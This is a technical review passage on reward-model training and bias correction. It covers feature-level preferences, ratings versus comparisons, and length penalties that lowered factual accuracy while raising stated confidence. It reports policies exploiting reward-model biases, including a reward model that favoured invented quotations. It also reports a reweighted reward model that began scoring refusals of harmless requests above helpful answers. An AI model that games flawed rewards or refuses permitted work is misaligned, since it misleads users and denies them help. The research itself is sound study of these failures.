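A preference label leaves the reason for a choice unstated. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people for the reason as well. One of their tasks is choosing mushrooms, where the reward is a weighted sum of features such as colour, shape and weight. People say which mushroom they prefer, and also whose colour or shape they prefer. The training loss combines both kinds of answer:

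$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{mushrooms}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Each part is a Bradley-Terry loss, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

People can also describe what mattered to them, and the method treats any feature they don't mention as irrelevant. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with features $(0, 1)$ to one with $(10, 2)$ and mentions only the first feature. The method swaps the two mushrooms' values for the second feature and adds a new pair, in which $(0, 2)$ beats $(10, 1)$. The two pairs have difference vectors $(-10, -1)$ and $(-10, 1)$, which average to $(-10, 0)$, so the accidental contrast in the second feature cancels. With $k$ unmentioned features, one comparison can produce up to $2^k - 1$ new pairs.

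In simulations of choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference labels. In a user study, the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort. But the method needs a list of features that people can judge separately. When someone doesn't mention a feature, it may only be because the two options didn't differ in it. Responses written in ordinary language have no such list, and features like tone and accuracy are hard to swap independently.

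Training on written explanations did not help in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare two responses and write out the labeller's reasons before naming the winner. This model scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for the same model trained to name only the winner. The result shows that adding a reason to the label doesn't ensure that the model learns to judge by it. It is weak evidence against explanations in general, because the dataset had fewer than 7,000 training pairs and labellers wrote their reasons in free form.

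### Ratings instead of comparisons

If comparing responses causes reward models to learn contrasts, training on absolute ratings should avoid the problem. Let $s$ be the rating of a response with hidden representation $h$, and $r$ its current score. With half the squared error as the loss, one training step changes the reward head to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(s - r)\,h$$

When a reward model is trained on ratings, the update contains the whole representation $h$, whereas a comparison contributes only the difference $h^+ - h^-$. The model can therefore learn from ratings about a feature that never differs within a pair, as long as it differs between prompts. Ratings don't help the model separate quality from a surface cue that accompanies it throughout the data, because the cue then predicts high ratings just as well as it predicts wins.

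Training on ratings also carries a risk, because the model can attribute differences between questions to features of the answers. Suppose a pleasant question has two one-paragraph answers, rated 5 and 4, and an unpleasant question has two three-paragraph answers, rated 3 and 2. In each pair, the correct answer is rated one point higher. A rating model can fit all four ratings by starting at 5, adding one point for correctness and subtracting one per paragraph. On a new question, it then gives a one-paragraph wrong answer 4 points and a three-paragraph correct answer only 3. A model trained on comparisons would not learn this penalty from these pairs, because both answers in each pair are the same length. But if the labellers did dislike long answers, the model could learn that only from the ratings.

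Lee and colleagues proved that neither single ratings nor differences between ratings are always better. They find that differences do worse when prompts cause little distortion and the responses to a prompt rarely differ in what matters. They also tested both methods on 1,000 prompts, using rewards from three public reward models as the ratings. Differences led to reliably better choices of response when each training prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512 responses per prompt, using differences reduced the average loss from choosing a worse response by 10% to 24%. Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, and the theory does not cover labels that record only which response won.

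Wang and colleagues made the closest comparison for language reward models. Their labellers rated two responses and then chose between them, so a model trained on ratings and a model trained on choices could learn from the same responses and people.

| Training | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, standard Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
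| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Whether the labels were ratings or comparisons made little difference once the loss accounted for how strongly people preferred one response. The two kinds of label did record partly different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, which may explain why combining the methods worked best. Ratings also give scores a common scale across prompts, which comparisons within a prompt can't. The rating model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, whereas the final comparison model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

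Equal accuracy doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally biased, especially when formatting can help a model pass the benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not compare them for length or hedging bias. The best evidence on that question is still that Wu and colleagues' rating-trained models were fragile under paraphrase, which suggests that gaps in the data cause much of the problem and that switching to ratings would not remove it.

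### Penalising length made a policy less accurate

Removing one bias does not change the other contrasts in the data. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to counter five biases, three became weaker and two became stronger. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when correcting one bias leads a policy to exploit another.

They demonstrated it by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with reinforcement learning against the Llama-based Skywork-V2 reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each score and trained four policies for each value of $\lambda$. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on factual questions from TriviaQA, for which the policies also output their confidence.

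| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and did not affect multiple-choice accuracy. But at the highest penalty, the policies answered far fewer factual questions correctly and were slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only response length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

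Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score poorly, and so pushes the policy towards confident answers. The rise in confidence fits this explanation, but it accounts for only 4 of the 19 points by which the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew. The other 15 came from a fall in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model scored the penalised policies' confident answers more highly, so the reason for this fall remains uncertain. The fall also varied widely, with a 95% interval for accuracy of 29% to 52% at the highest penalty. The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

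The reward model had other exploitable biases. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit in which it rewarded 10 of 17 tested features that a strong language model rated as making responses worse, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

### Why a fixed test set can't show where a bias went

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true value of every response. Whether a correction helps also depends on the policy's starting point, and the test responses contain no information about it.

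A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose the features of a policy's responses follow a joint Gaussian distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weight $a$ on length. Under the usual drift penalty of strength $\beta$, removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's average for any feature $\phi$ by

$$-\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \text{length})$$

where the covariance is over the starting policy's responses. The same formula applies to true value. With $a/\beta = 1$, four starting policies could produce four different outcomes from the same correction.

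| Covariance of value with length | Covariance of confidence with length | Change in value | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a new bias |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

If longer responses from the starting policy tend to be more hedged, removing the reward for length makes the policy's responses more confident. If longer responses also tend to be better, removing that reward lowers the value of the policy's responses. The reward model's scores on a fixed benchmark are the same in all four cases.

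A second theorem shows that we can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true value and the other unwanted features in responses from policies trained with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found none with a full set of these measurements. Five made the policy worse in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence came from the researchers' own tests. Another twelve, including Kim and colleagues' method, reportedly improved the policy, but too few other features were measured. For the remaining thirteen, the results did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

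The problem isn't limited to penalties, since several of these methods change the training pairs. When Singhal and colleagues balanced RLCD for length, simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the standard one only 44% of the time. Patterning, another method in the survey, reweighted Skywork pairs to improve performance on RM-Bench. Accuracy on one group of easy safety pairs fell by 44 points because the new weights reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The reward model had apparently begun to score refusals of harmless requests above helpful answers.

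Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should measure the resulting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, since even a good result covers only the features they measure. They should also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because halving every score affects training in the same way as doubling the drift penalty but leaves the rankings unchanged. If the policy gets worse, applying only part of the correction can show whether it was too strong or had removed a real sign of quality.
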